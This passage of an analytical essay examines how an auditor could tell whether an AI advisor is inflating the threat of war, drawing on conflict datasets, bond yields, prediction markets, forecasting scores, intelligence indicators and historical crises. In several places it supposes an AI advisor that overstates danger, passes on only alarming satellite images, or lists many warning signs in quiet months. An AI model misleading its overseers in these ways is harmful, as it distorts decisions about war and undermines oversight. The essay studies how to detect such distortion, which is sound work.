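Fan's database responds most strongly, partly because its model is designed to look only for consequential events. It has also had the most thorough recent check. Six research assistants reconstructed the events for 200 cases, each covering one pair of countries in one year, without using generative AI or seeing the model's output. Their yearly scores correlated with the model's at 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 correlation between assistants. Three of the model's 856 events were fabricated, including a 2006 visit to Angola by Condoleezza Rice.

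The check is less reassuring for an auditor than for an economist. The sample left out pairs of countries in years for which the model had recorded no events, and invented hostility would distort a baseline most in quiet years. The model also compiled its record with hindsight, so its rating of a dispute's seriousness could reflect the fact that the dispute later led to war. An auditor has to judge a dispute while the outcome is still open. An auditor who checks one language model against events selected by another also cannot assume that the two make different mistakes.

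Datasets that rely on human coders avoid that last problem. The best known are ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which publishes weekly, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose main release is annual. Their coders read the reports and try to record each incident once. But they mainly record violence, and the Uppsala event data includes only incidents in which somebody died, so a near-collision between American and Chinese warships would not appear. For two powers that have not fought each other in decades, such a dataset would show nothing in either calm or dangerous years.

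Votes in the UN General Assembly come from official records, so neither journalists nor language models can distort them. However, they measure agreement on the questions that come before the Assembly, so they can't serve as a baseline for tension between countries. By that measure, India and Pakistan have grown closer over the decades because they vote alike on postcolonial issues, and Greece and Turkey appear to have consistently friendly relations.

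### Why threats are easier to inflate than acts

Suppose an AI advisor overstates the danger of war with a rival. Officials repeat the warning to reporters, and newspapers accurately report that officials fear a war. These articles match the Geopolitical Risk query almost word for word. Hypothetically, if 60 more of a month's 30,000 articles matched, the matching share would rise from 2 to 2.2 percent and the index from 100 to 110. An auditor who saw the index rise along with the advisor's alarm could mistake the rise for independent support, even though the advisor's warning partly caused it.

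False reports of acts are harder to sustain. If newspapers report that one navy has fired on another, investigators can inspect the ship, and a government has every reason to deny a false report. A report that officials are afraid can't be disproved this way, even if they have little reason for fear. Still, the false story of Chinese cargo planes flying military aid to Iran described an act, and an automated coder could have recorded it as one. A real act can also result from a false alarm, as would have happened if US personnel had boarded the Chinese ship.

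The threats and acts indices move separately to some extent, with a correlation of 0.59 since 1900 and 0.45 since 1985. Caldara and Iacoviello used data from 1986 to 2019 to estimate how each index responds to an unexpected jump in the other. Threats rise sharply after a jump in acts, but acts rise only slightly and briefly after a jump in threats.

A rise in threats alone can reflect real danger. Some threats lead to no violence because the other side backs down or the two sides negotiate, and the danger may have been severe until they did. In October 1962, for example, the threats index soared, but no war followed.

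### Too few great-power crises

An auditor would need many past crises with similar readings to turn an index reading into a probability of war, and there are very few such crises between great powers. Caldara and Iacoviello list the 15 largest shocks to their index since 1900. The ones after October 1962 are the Yom Kippur War, the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, the Gulf War, the attacks of 11 September and the Iraq War, none of which was a direct confrontation between great powers.

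In four great-power episodes, the threats index rose before any war between the powers concerned: the American break with Germany in February 1917, the German move into Czechoslovakia in 1938, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. War followed in 1917 and 1939 but not in the 1960s. The estimated chance of war is therefore 50 percent, but the sample is so small that a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 93 percent. Even that range assumes that 1917 and 1962 were comparable, though nuclear weapons arrived in between. A different problem is that the outbreak of war in 1914 seems to have taken the newspapers largely by surprise.

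The acts index is no easier to calibrate. It rises when fighting begins, so an auditor can't infer from a high reading how likely war was the month before. Smaller acts, such as border clashes, are common enough to study, but most happen between states that behave differently from nuclear powers. Researchers have catalogued 476 international crises from 1918 to 2015. That sample is large enough for statistics, but an estimate based on all of them would depend mainly on regional disputes.

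### Which series could serve as a baseline?

An auditor needs a series that shows how relations have changed since the reference period. The main Geopolitical Risk index is a poor choice because more than half of its matches since 1960 come from the threat categories. The acts index is safer, but it covers the whole world, so it would be high during a war with Iran regardless of what was happening between Washington and Beijing.

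For one pair of states, the most useful series is probably a short list of serious acts compiled by hand. Fan's research assistants offer a model. Every month, two coders who have not seen the advisor's assessments would separately search for what each state did to the other, record each incident once and score it, without using generative AI. Fan's assistants had up to 75 minutes for a whole year of one relationship. If each coder instead spent 75 minutes on every month, the work would take the two of them a combined 30 hours a year. An auditor should keep the hostile and friendly scores separate, so that a prisoner exchange cannot cancel out a blockade, and should expect the coders to disagree fairly often, as Fan's did.

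Such a list could support an advisor's alarm if it showed serious hostile acts increasing as the alarm grew. If it showed no increase, the auditor would have reason to ask what else the advisor had relied on, but could not yet conclude that the advisor had inflated the threat, since the advisor may know of preparations that are still secret.

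## Do markets and forecasters offer an independent estimate?

Market prices and scored forecasts might be less distorted by manufactured alarm than counts of news reports are, because investors and forecasters lose money or reputation when they are wrong. An investor who sells bonds because of a report that an official fears war may lose money to a buyer who judged the danger better, while the newspaper that published the report loses nothing if the war never comes. Records of bond prices go back two centuries, so an auditor can also check how prices behaved before real wars.

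### Bond prices before the world wars

A government bond pays a fixed sum each year. When investors fear that a war will make the government default or print money, they sell, and the price falls. This raises the yield, which is the yearly payment as a percentage of the price. A bond that pays £4 a year yields 4 percent at a price of £100 and 5 percent at £80.

*Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) used such yields to examine whether investors in London, then the world's largest capital market, saw the world wars coming. These are some of its weekly figures for the summer of 1914, in percent. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June.

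| Date | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 |

British yields were slightly lower in mid-July 1914 than before Franz Ferdinand's assassination, and only Austrian yields had risen much. Britain entered the war on 4 August. If an AI advisor had warned on 17 July of a general European war, an auditor relying on London bond prices would probably have called the warning inflated.

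A few days later there were no prices to consult. The Vienna exchange closed on 27 July, the other continental exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London did not reopen until January.

Investors expected a European war to be costly, but they seem to have stayed calm because they thought it was unlikely. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes decades of predictions that such a war would ruin bondholders, including an 1899 estimate that securities would lose 25 to 50 percent. Ferguson argues that war was in fact unlikely on the information available, and that historians make it look inevitable with hindsight. But well-informed people may have misjudged the danger, and we can't tell from their prices which explanation is right. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) give investors more credit, suggesting that they had begun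 to anticipate major wars in the troubled years before 1914.

Investors did better before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, French bonds began to slide in 1935, and money was leaving London more than a year and a half before the war. Ferguson thinks investors may have priced in the war one to three years ahead. But the Depression and a wave of government defaults also affected bond prices, so an auditor at the time would have struggled to tell how much of the fall came from fear of war.

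Ferguson attributes the improvement to memories of 1914, and tentatively suggests that a world war stops influencing investors after about 25 years. If he is right, today's traders, who have never lived through a war between great powers, might be slow to notice one approaching. Markets' sensitivity to political events can also change over a few decades. Such events moved the London bond market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880, and Ferguson (2006) examined why. An auditor who had used the earlier period to learn how yields responded to political tension would have misread yields in the later one.

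### Were investors wrong, or only unlucky?

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields to estimate how much risk investors saw before wars within and between states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to react with surprise when it began. Their estimates did not improve over the two centuries.

Investors' surprise when a war breaks out does not prove that they underestimated the risk. *Pricing Conflict Risk* (Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño, 2023) examines whether price swings after violence show that markets misjudged the risk. If a war would cut a bond's value from 100 to 70, and investors correctly put the chance of war at 20 percent, they will pay 94. The price then drops by 24 if war comes and rises by 6 if it doesn't. If one in five such crises leads to war, the four gains of 6 cancel the one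 loss of 24, so the investors made no systematic mistake. A researcher who studied only the war would see only the loss, so a fair test has to include the crises that ended peacefully.

Chadefaux also raises the possibility that forecasts of war can prevent the wars they predict. If falling bond prices alert leaders to a danger, the leaders may back down, and the wars that still happen will mostly be ones that investors missed. In an invented example, investors recognise the danger in 10 of 15 crises, and leaders then avoid war in 8 of those 10. The 5 crises that investors miss all end in war. As a result, 5 of the 7 wars surprise investors, even though they recognise the danger in two thirds of the crises.

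### From a price to a probability

An auditor who wants a probability of war from a bond price has to assume how much investors would lose in that war:

fall in price = rise in probability of war × loss if war comes

The British bonds in the table had no repayment date, so their price was inversely proportional to their yield. When the yield rose from 3.29 to 3.55 percent in the last two weeks of July 1914, the price fell by about 7.3 percent. If investors expected a war to cost them half their money, this fall implies that they had raised its probability by about 15 percentage points. The increase would be 29 points if they expected to lose a quarter, and 73 points if they expected to lose a tenth. These figures don't account for the scramble for cash that week, which would also have pushed prices down.

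Investors may also demand extra compensation for bearing the risk of war. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 in peace and 60 in war, and the true chance of war is 10 percent. The average payoff is 96. If investors will pay only 93 because of the risk, an auditor who overlooks this discount will infer a 17.5 percent chance of war.

*War Discourse and Disaster Premia* offers some evidence of this from 160 years of stock returns and seven million New York Times articles. Returns tended to be higher after the newspaper wrote more about war, though this coverage explained only a little over 1 percent of the variation in returns. One explanation is that investors demand lower prices when the danger is greater. Another is that war coverage frightens them into selling too cheaply, in which case manufactured alarm could lower prices too.

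The auditor's choice of bonds also matters. *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 300,000 monthly bond prices from over 90 countries since 1822. Military threats lowered the bond prices of threatened states but not those of the states making the threats. If an advisor warns that a rival is about to attack its neighbour, steady prices for the rival's bonds are therefore no reason to doubt the warning.

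Market prices may reflect very little of the risk of nuclear war. Markets hardly moved during the Cuban Missile Crisis, although the index of newspaper threats rose sharply. According to Ferguson, investors did not know that US bombers were on their highest alert short of war, and governments restricted dealings in gold and currencies. But he thinks the main reason was that business calculations could not account for a war with hydrogen bombs. Money would be of little use after such a war, so an investor who expects one has little reason to sell, and the probability of war could rise a good deal without moving prices.

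### Betting on the event itself

Prediction markets avoid some of the guesswork about losses. A contract might pay $1 if two states go to war by December and nothing if they don't, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12 percent.

The meaning of a prediction market's price depends on how the contract is worded. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) describes a craze for bets on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by March. A leader can lose power through a foreign attack, a coup or an illness, so even a perfectly accurate price would not give the probability of war. A contract on nuclear war has the same defect as a bond, because few people would expect to collect after such a war.

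Market prices are especially hard to interpret when the probability is low. Suppose a contract on war within a year trades at 3 cents. A trader who is certain of peace can pay 97 cents for the opposite contract and collect $1 a year later, a return of 3.1 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent, the trader has no financial reason to make the trade, and the price can stay at 3 cents even if the real chance of war is far smaller. An auditor could mistake that price for evidence supporting an alarmed advisor.

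People with secret knowledge can make a market price more accurate. An officer who bets on an operation before it begins does this, though probably illegally and at some risk to the operation. But the officer knows only one government's plans. Trades by American insiders can improve a market's predictions of American strikes, while there may be no trader who knows what the adversary intends. Dishonest traders can also make a market less accurate, for instance by tampering with the source that settles a bet.

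### Statistical forecasts of conflict

Researchers who build statistical models of conflict can publish their methods and forecasts, so outsiders can check both. One of the best-known projects is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast deaths in armed conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Some forecasts covered whole countries, and others covered squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East.

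The organisers wanted probabilities for a range of outcomes because an average can hide a small chance of disaster. A 60 percent chance of 2 deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths.

The contest covers conflicts in which at least one side is a government, and most of those are civil wars. Even so, 87 percent of the monthly country records show no deaths. In an earlier VIEWS competition, a model that always predicted no change beat most of the others on common measures, and even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. An auditor concerned with nuclear rivals needs to predict that kind of outbreak. For the United States and China, a forecast of no deaths next month has been right for decades, and its record would still be excellent just before a war began.

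Statistical models can also overstate danger. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with another model, ShapeFinder, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and ShapeFinder predicted that many in each of 8. Only 7 squares actually had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled the previous year's deaths, spread over a wider area. This single example doesn't show that VIEWS overpredicts in general.

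*Catching the trigger* is closer to what an auditor needs, because it models military disputes between pairs of states, month by month, from 1995 to 2014. Most of its inputs are counts of news events from ICEWS, so it shares the weaknesses of event data. The researchers also left many peaceful months out of the data because they vastly outnumber disputes. This technique is common, but it can inflate the model's risk estimates.

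Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers kept every dispute but only one in 100 peaceful months. If the model then gives a 50 percent chance of a dispute, similar months in the thinned data were split evenly between dispute and peace. In the real world there would be 100 peaceful months for each dispute, so the true chance is about 1 percent. Researchers can correct for this, but an official who saw the uncorrected figure would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 50.

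Some forecasts rely on newspapers alone. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index from a century of articles and found that reports of conflict rose sharply before wars. The index could predict a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence", using only information available at the time.

An earlier conference abstract, Chadefaux's *Early Warning Signals for War in the News*, reported that the index forecast over 70 percent of large wars and gave false alarms in 16 percent of observations. Because large wars are so rare, most of its warnings would still be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 observations came before a large war, the index would flag 7 of them and about 160 others, so only about 4 percent of its warnings would be right. Bond markets seem to warn too rarely, so an auditor who relied on them would be more likely to dismiss a warranted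 warning. The index seems to warn too often, so an auditor who relied on it would be more likely to accept an inflated one.

### What the Brier score can show

A single outcome can't prove a 20 percent forecast right or wrong, so grading forecasters requires a way to score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

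If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part comes from chance, and the forecaster can't change it. The second part is the penalty for error, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

This works well for frequent events. For one rare catastrophe, it hardly distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose the true chance of war between two great powers is 2 percent a year, and three forecasters each give the same answer every year for 30 years:

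| Yearly forecast | Score in a peaceful year | Score in a year of war | 30-year average, no war | 30-year average, one war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0333 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0367 |

A forecaster who called war impossible gets a perfect score if peace holds. Even if one war breaks out, that forecaster scores less than 0.001 worse than one whose estimate was right all along.

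If the true yearly chance of war is 2 percent, a forecaster who says 10 percent will have a Brier score that is worse than an accurate forecaster's by an average of 0.0064 a year. But the yearly gap typically varies by about 0.022, depending on whether war comes, so it would take roughly 50 years for the average gap to reach twice its chance variation. By the same standard, telling a forecaster who says 0 percent from the accurate one would take nearly 800 years.

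The Brier score also does not account for how bad an event is, so a border skirmish and a world war both count as 1. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the distribution of war deaths as extremely fat-tailed, which means a few enormous wars account for much of all war deaths.

### Forecasters who use the same AI systems

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals faced a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bot team scored 1.25 points lower on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

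The questions ranged from Tesla deliveries to geopolitics, and all had answers within months. The overall result therefore doesn't show how well either side judges the risk of war, or whether it tends to overestimate that risk.

Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions, but it could make a bot underestimate the risk of war. An auditor who used such a bot as a baseline could then mistake a warranted warning for an inflated one.

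The bots may also share the advisor's errors. The best of Metaculus' own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and news summaries, and the winning bot used GPT-5 for some of its research. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covers the autumn 2025 tournament, describes a contest in which everyone uses frontier models. The Pentagon offers its staff models from some of the same companies. If one of those models exaggerates hostile intent, an advisor and a bot built on it could agree for that reason alone. Human forecasters who consult chatbots could pick up the same error and trade on it, which would affect market prices.

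An auditor could instead commission a small panel of forecasters who, like the coders compiling a list of serious acts, work without AI and never see the advisor's assessments. If the panel forecasts small, frequent events, the auditor could start scoring its forecasts early. The auditor should probably combine the forecasters' answers, since the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) found that combining the models in the earlier VIEWS competition gave a significantly better forecast than the average single model.

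Such a panel would still lack the advisor's secret intelligence. If the auditor gave it classified reports, an AI system might have produced some of them.

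## Which signs of an adversary's intentions are hard to fake?

Before an army can attack, it has to move ammunition, fuel, trucks and doctors into place. Intelligence services watch for these preparations because a government can lie about its plans much more easily than it can invade without supplies. The preparations could also give an auditor a baseline closer to the adversary's decisions than newspaper counts or bond prices, as long as the auditor can observe them without relying on the AI advisor.

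### Lists drawn up in advance

In about 1948, US intelligence agencies began listing the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains this method, known as indications-and-warning analysis. Grabo specialised in it for three decades as a US government analyst, and wrote the original version of the book as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

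Analysts compile a list of warning signs from what every army must do before a war, what they know of the state's military doctrine, and what that state did in earlier crises. Crises that ended in war are the most useful, because when a crisis ends without war, nobody can be sure which steps were real preparations. A broad heading such as mobilisation may cover a dozen specific items.

Analysts enter each unusual event in a chronology under the date it happened, not the date they heard about it. Reports of a fuel shortage, a cancelled state visit and a call-up of doctors might arrive weeks apart and seem unrelated. If all three events happened in the same week, they may reflect a single decision.

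Grabo describes how Japanese intelligence used similar reasoning in 1945, while Soviet forces were building up in the Far East. The Japanese had estimated that the Soviets would need at least 100 days of military shipments on the Trans-Siberian Railroad before an attack. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops, which suggested the combat units were already in place. Japanese analysts concluded the attack could come at any time after 1 August, and it came on 8 August.

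Counting the items on a list is much less useful. Grabo writes that "the mere ticking off of items" has never produced a warning. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of a long list, and collectors detect only some of that fraction. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had a list of 292 indicators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 200 items, a real attack would involve 40, and collectors would detect 10. If each item also has a 3 percent chance of turning up in an ordinary month, about 6 will appear when nothing is wrong, and 10 would not be very unusual. An AI advisor could therefore produce an impressive list of warning signs in a quiet month.

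A lack of signs is weak evidence of safety. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and their missiles to Cuba, and no rumour of the movement reached the West from inside the USSR. US analysts noticed only because the force had to travel by sea. Grabo points out that a daily report of normal conditions would be right about 95 percent of the time even if its writers had no current information.

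### Signals, indices and the price of a bluff

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in a 1970 book why some signs deserve more trust than others. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he distinguished signals, which a state can send with little effort, from indices, which demand too many resources or are too closely tied to the state's basic character to fake. A speech threatening to invade an island is a signal, while a fleet of landing craft is closer to an index, because the invasion would require one and few states would build it just to make an impression.

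In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon analysed how a state can make its signals credible. It can sink costs, which means spending resources it can't recover, or tie its hands, which means making it painful to back down later. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) summarises the reasoning. If an action requires no sacrifice, states with good and bad intentions can take it equally easily, so it can't help an observer tell them apart.

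In an invented example, a state hopes to frighten its neighbour into a concession worth 10. A threatening speech costs it nothing, an exercise costs 3, and a call-up of reservists costs 12. A bluffing state will make the speech and hold the exercise, but it won't call up reservists, because that would cost more than the concession is worth. A state that plans to attack needs the reservists anyway. The call-up therefore distinguishes the two, but if the concession were worth 20, a bluffing state would call up reservists too.

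Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) argues that even a purely verbal threat can carry information, because it may damage the whole relationship between the two states. A state that doesn't care much about the dispute has a reason not to take that risk.

The table ranks some common signs by roughly how much an adversary would have to give up to fake them. The order is a judgement and would differ between countries.

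| Sign | Cost to a state that is bluffing | Other reasons for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening speech | Almost nothing, unless the leader would lose face by backing down | Domestic politics, bargaining |
| Military exercise | Fuel, and troops who are unavailable for other tasks | Routine training |
| Field hospitals and blood supplies | Doctors, drugs, and blood that expires within weeks | A very realistic exercise |
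| Call-up of reservists | Workers and trucks taken from the civilian economy | Fear of attack |
| Dispersal of nuclear forces | A risk of accidents, and of frightening the other side into striking first | Fear of attack |

A state's most expensive actions are not always the most informative about its intentions. A state that disperses its nuclear weapons is probably taking the danger seriously, but it may be afraid of an attack rather than planning one. Grabo suggests judging defensive measures by whether the state's offensive forces are also growing. If they are not, the measures are probably only defensive.

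Medical preparations cost less, but they may be better evidence of a coming attack. Grabo thinks an army's wartime and peacetime needs may differ more in medicine than in any other kind of supply, and that some medical measures appear to be unique to war. A government that knows its rivals watch for blood supplies could still send some to the border as a bluff.

Military exercises are especially ambiguous because they can conceal preparations for an attack. A sudden end to routine training can also be a warning, since an army that expects to fight calls its units back from distant training ranges. Grabo therefore considers "Things look pretty quiet" a potentially dangerous report. An AI advisor that treated less activity as less danger would miss this warning.

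An auditor also has to distinguish between how hard it is to fake a sign and how hard it is to fake a report of it. Setting up a field hospital takes real doctors and equipment, but a chatbot can make up a report of one in a sentence, and a forger can fabricate the satellite image. The difficulty of faking a sign only helps the auditor if they can trace the report back to a person or sensor that observed it.

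### Czechoslovakia, Romania and the same set of signs

Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 to end its political reforms. Some of the units had been waiting at the border since early May. Moscow announced a series of exercises to explain the troop movements, and Grabo says much US intelligence reporting repeated these explanations as fact.

The supply build-up was harder to explain away. The Soviet army took trucks and drivers from civilian work during the harvest, when farms needed them most. Analysts who expected an invasion found this even more persuasive than the troops around the border, who might have been there to pressure the Czechoslovak government. Grabo saw no reason for supplies on that scale except an invasion.

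Other analysts saw the same build-up and doubted that Moscow would invade, because doing so would damage its relations with the United States and with Western communist parties. Specialists in counting foreign units were also slow to accept any division they could not identify. By early August there were 11 or 12 Soviet divisions in Poland instead of the usual two, a number that even the more alarmed analysts would hardly have believed at the time. When no attack came in the first days of August, concern eased, although supplies were still moving forward.

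After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, many of those who had been most surprised began to worry that Romania would be next. One senior official argued that they had been wrong not to assume the worst about Czechoslovakia and should now do so about Romania. But there was almost no sign of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border. The alarm came mainly from the shock of having failed to foresee the first invasion, which makes it a good example of manufactured alarm.

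The same physical signs would have helped an auditor in both cases, because they supported the alarm about Czechoslovakia but gave little support to the alarm about Romania. An AI advisor could raise a similarly weak alarm if its developers made it more cautious after an embarrassing missed warning.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced that many were leaving. So when their numbers grew again that autumn, observers had a recent example of a build-up without an invasion. In December Moscow demanded that NATO stop expanding, which gave it an obvious reason to bluff. Russia described some of the deployments as exercises, and on 15 February 2022 it announced that some units were returning to base, nine days before it invaded.

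Washington and London believed the threat was real. They had satellite images of the troops and secret intelligence about Russian planning. In late January, US officials told Reuters that Russia was moving blood supplies close to Ukraine, which Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, publicly denied. On 18 February, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

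The French could see the build-up too. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be enormously costly and had thought Russia had other options. The German government also seems to have been unprepared, since the head of its foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to be driven out. Some Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

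It is harder to know what Kyiv believed. President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the warnings in public, but he also worried that panic would wreck the economy. His calm statements could have badly misled an auditor who took them as an independent estimate of the danger.

The French were right that the war would badly hurt Russia, but they were wrong to expect this to deter Putin. American officials estimated that Russia had up to 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, a small force for occupying a country of about 40 million people. Russia attacked even though it was reasonable to conclude that this force could not conquer Ukraine.

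An auditor who used the opinions of Paris and Berlin as a baseline would probably have wrongly judged the American warning to be inflated. The physical signs would have shown that an attack was possible and that Russia was spending a good deal to prepare for one, but not that Putin had decided to attack. For that, Washington and London relied on intelligence that an outside auditor would not have had. The American warning about Russia's intentions was warranted, but many officials overestimated the Russian army and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

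### Why honest observers disagree

Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary's long-term intentions. They covered three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

She found that intelligence services and leaders tended to pay attention to different signs, a pattern she calls selective attention. Intelligence services spend much of their effort tracking weapons, which they can count, so they tend to infer intentions from military strength. Leaders give more weight to vivid information, such as their impressions of a foreign leader they have met. They also interpret new evidence in line with what they already believe. A leader who distrusts an adversary may dismiss a concession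 as a trick even if the adversary sacrificed something to make it.

In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed an arms control treaty with the United States that called for cuts in both countries' nuclear forces, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. Both actions were costly, so observers who relied only on the theory of costly signals could still disagree about which mattered more.

An auditor can mistake a difference in emphasis for inflation of the threat. Suppose an adversary's military strength rises by 30 points on a scale of danger, while its diplomatic hostility falls by 10. An AI advisor that gives military strength 80 percent of the weight reports a rise of 22 points (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10). An auditor who gives diplomacy 80 percent of the weight finds a fall of 2 points. Their results differ by 24 points, though neither has invented or misread a fact. Before calling the difference inflation,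 the auditor should recalculate the baseline with the advisor's weights and check how much of the gap remains. If it disappears, the auditor still has to ask whether those weights are sensible and whether the advisor has changed them recently.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right about the adversary. Her cases also cover only Western democracies assessing undemocratic governments, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

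### Who chooses what the auditor sees?

Outsiders can now see many military preparations that only governments could watch during the Cold War. Commercial satellites photograph bases, and many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) describes companies that use AI to combine these sources. One of them, MizarVision, published counts of the aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar before the US attack on Iran.

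How good these companies are is unclear. MizarVision does not disclose its sources. Another company, Jing'an Technology, released what it claimed was a recording of two American stealth bombers communicating, and later deleted it. Former intelligence analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they doubted Chinese companies could intercept such communications. Other analysts noted that the US operation to capture Venezuela's president had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up months in advance.

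Someone also controls access to each type of evidence. A crew can switch off the transponder that broadcasts a ship's or aircraft's position. Vantor, an American satellite company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that during conflicts it limits requests for images of areas where US and allied forces are operating. An auditor could therefore lose access to some images when the alarm is highest. Intercepted communications may come closest to revealing a decision to attack, but the governments that collect them decide who can read them.

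An AI system may act as another gatekeeper by selecting which material reaches the auditor. Suppose a system screens 1,000 satellite images of an adversary's bases and finds more activity than usual in 40, less than usual in 40, and normal activity in the other 920. If it passes on only the 40 images with more activity, the auditor will see what looks like a large build-up, even though every image is real and overall activity has not changed.

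The auditor can't detect this by checking the 40 images more carefully. A random sample of 100 from all 1,000 would contain, on average, 4 images with more activity, 4 with less and 92 with nothing unusual. To draw that sample, the auditor needs access to the full collection and a record of its contents kept by someone other than the advisor.

### What the archives showed later

Governments sometimes open their files decades after a crisis, and retired officials may agree to talk, so historians can compare old assessments with what the adversary was thinking. In 1995 John Hines and two colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, completed a study of Soviet nuclear policy from 1965 to 1985, using interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal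 U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

Hines and his colleagues concluded that US analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. One general recalled a 1972 exercise that began with a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was asked to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister to confirm that this was only an exercise.

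Part of the American error came from misreading a sign that was very expensive to fake, the Soviet Union's enormous missile build-up. US analysts took it as evidence of aggressive intentions. According to the study, much of the build-up came from the defence industry, which had enough political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested. Some officials resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. The missiles were real, but they were weaker evidence of Soviet plans for war than the Americans thought.

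Soviet officers made a similar mistake. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together and had relatively little protection. Since those missiles might not survive a Soviet attack, the officers concluded that the United States must intend to fire them first. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike.

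US officials exaggerated some dangers, but Hines and his colleagues found that these officials had come to play down the chance that Moscow would strike first if it believed an American attack was coming. Subtracting a fixed amount from every US assessment of the Soviet threat would have made this error worse.

The study is limited as evidence because memories fade, people recall selectively, and retired officers may want to present their old plans as defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored it, was not fully persuaded that the defence industry had so much influence over the number of missiles. Not all American officials had misread Moscow, either. Those interviewed for the study generally agreed that Soviet leaders avoided risks and did not think they could win a nuclear war.

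Archives can help an auditor learn which signs misled earlier analysts, but they become available too late to show whether a current alarm is justified. Hines and his colleagues finished their work four years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the public could not read it until 2009.

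## What happened when the KGB measured the threat by computer?

In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model to track the balance of power with the United States and warn when an American attack was becoming likely. In 1981 it ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs of one. This effort, called Operation RYaN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI advisor. No American attack was coming, but the KGB's warnings became more urgent over the next three years.

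Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House. Censors removed many details about the Board's sources before the top-secret report was released, so readers can't judge how reliable those sources were.

### A score for Soviet power

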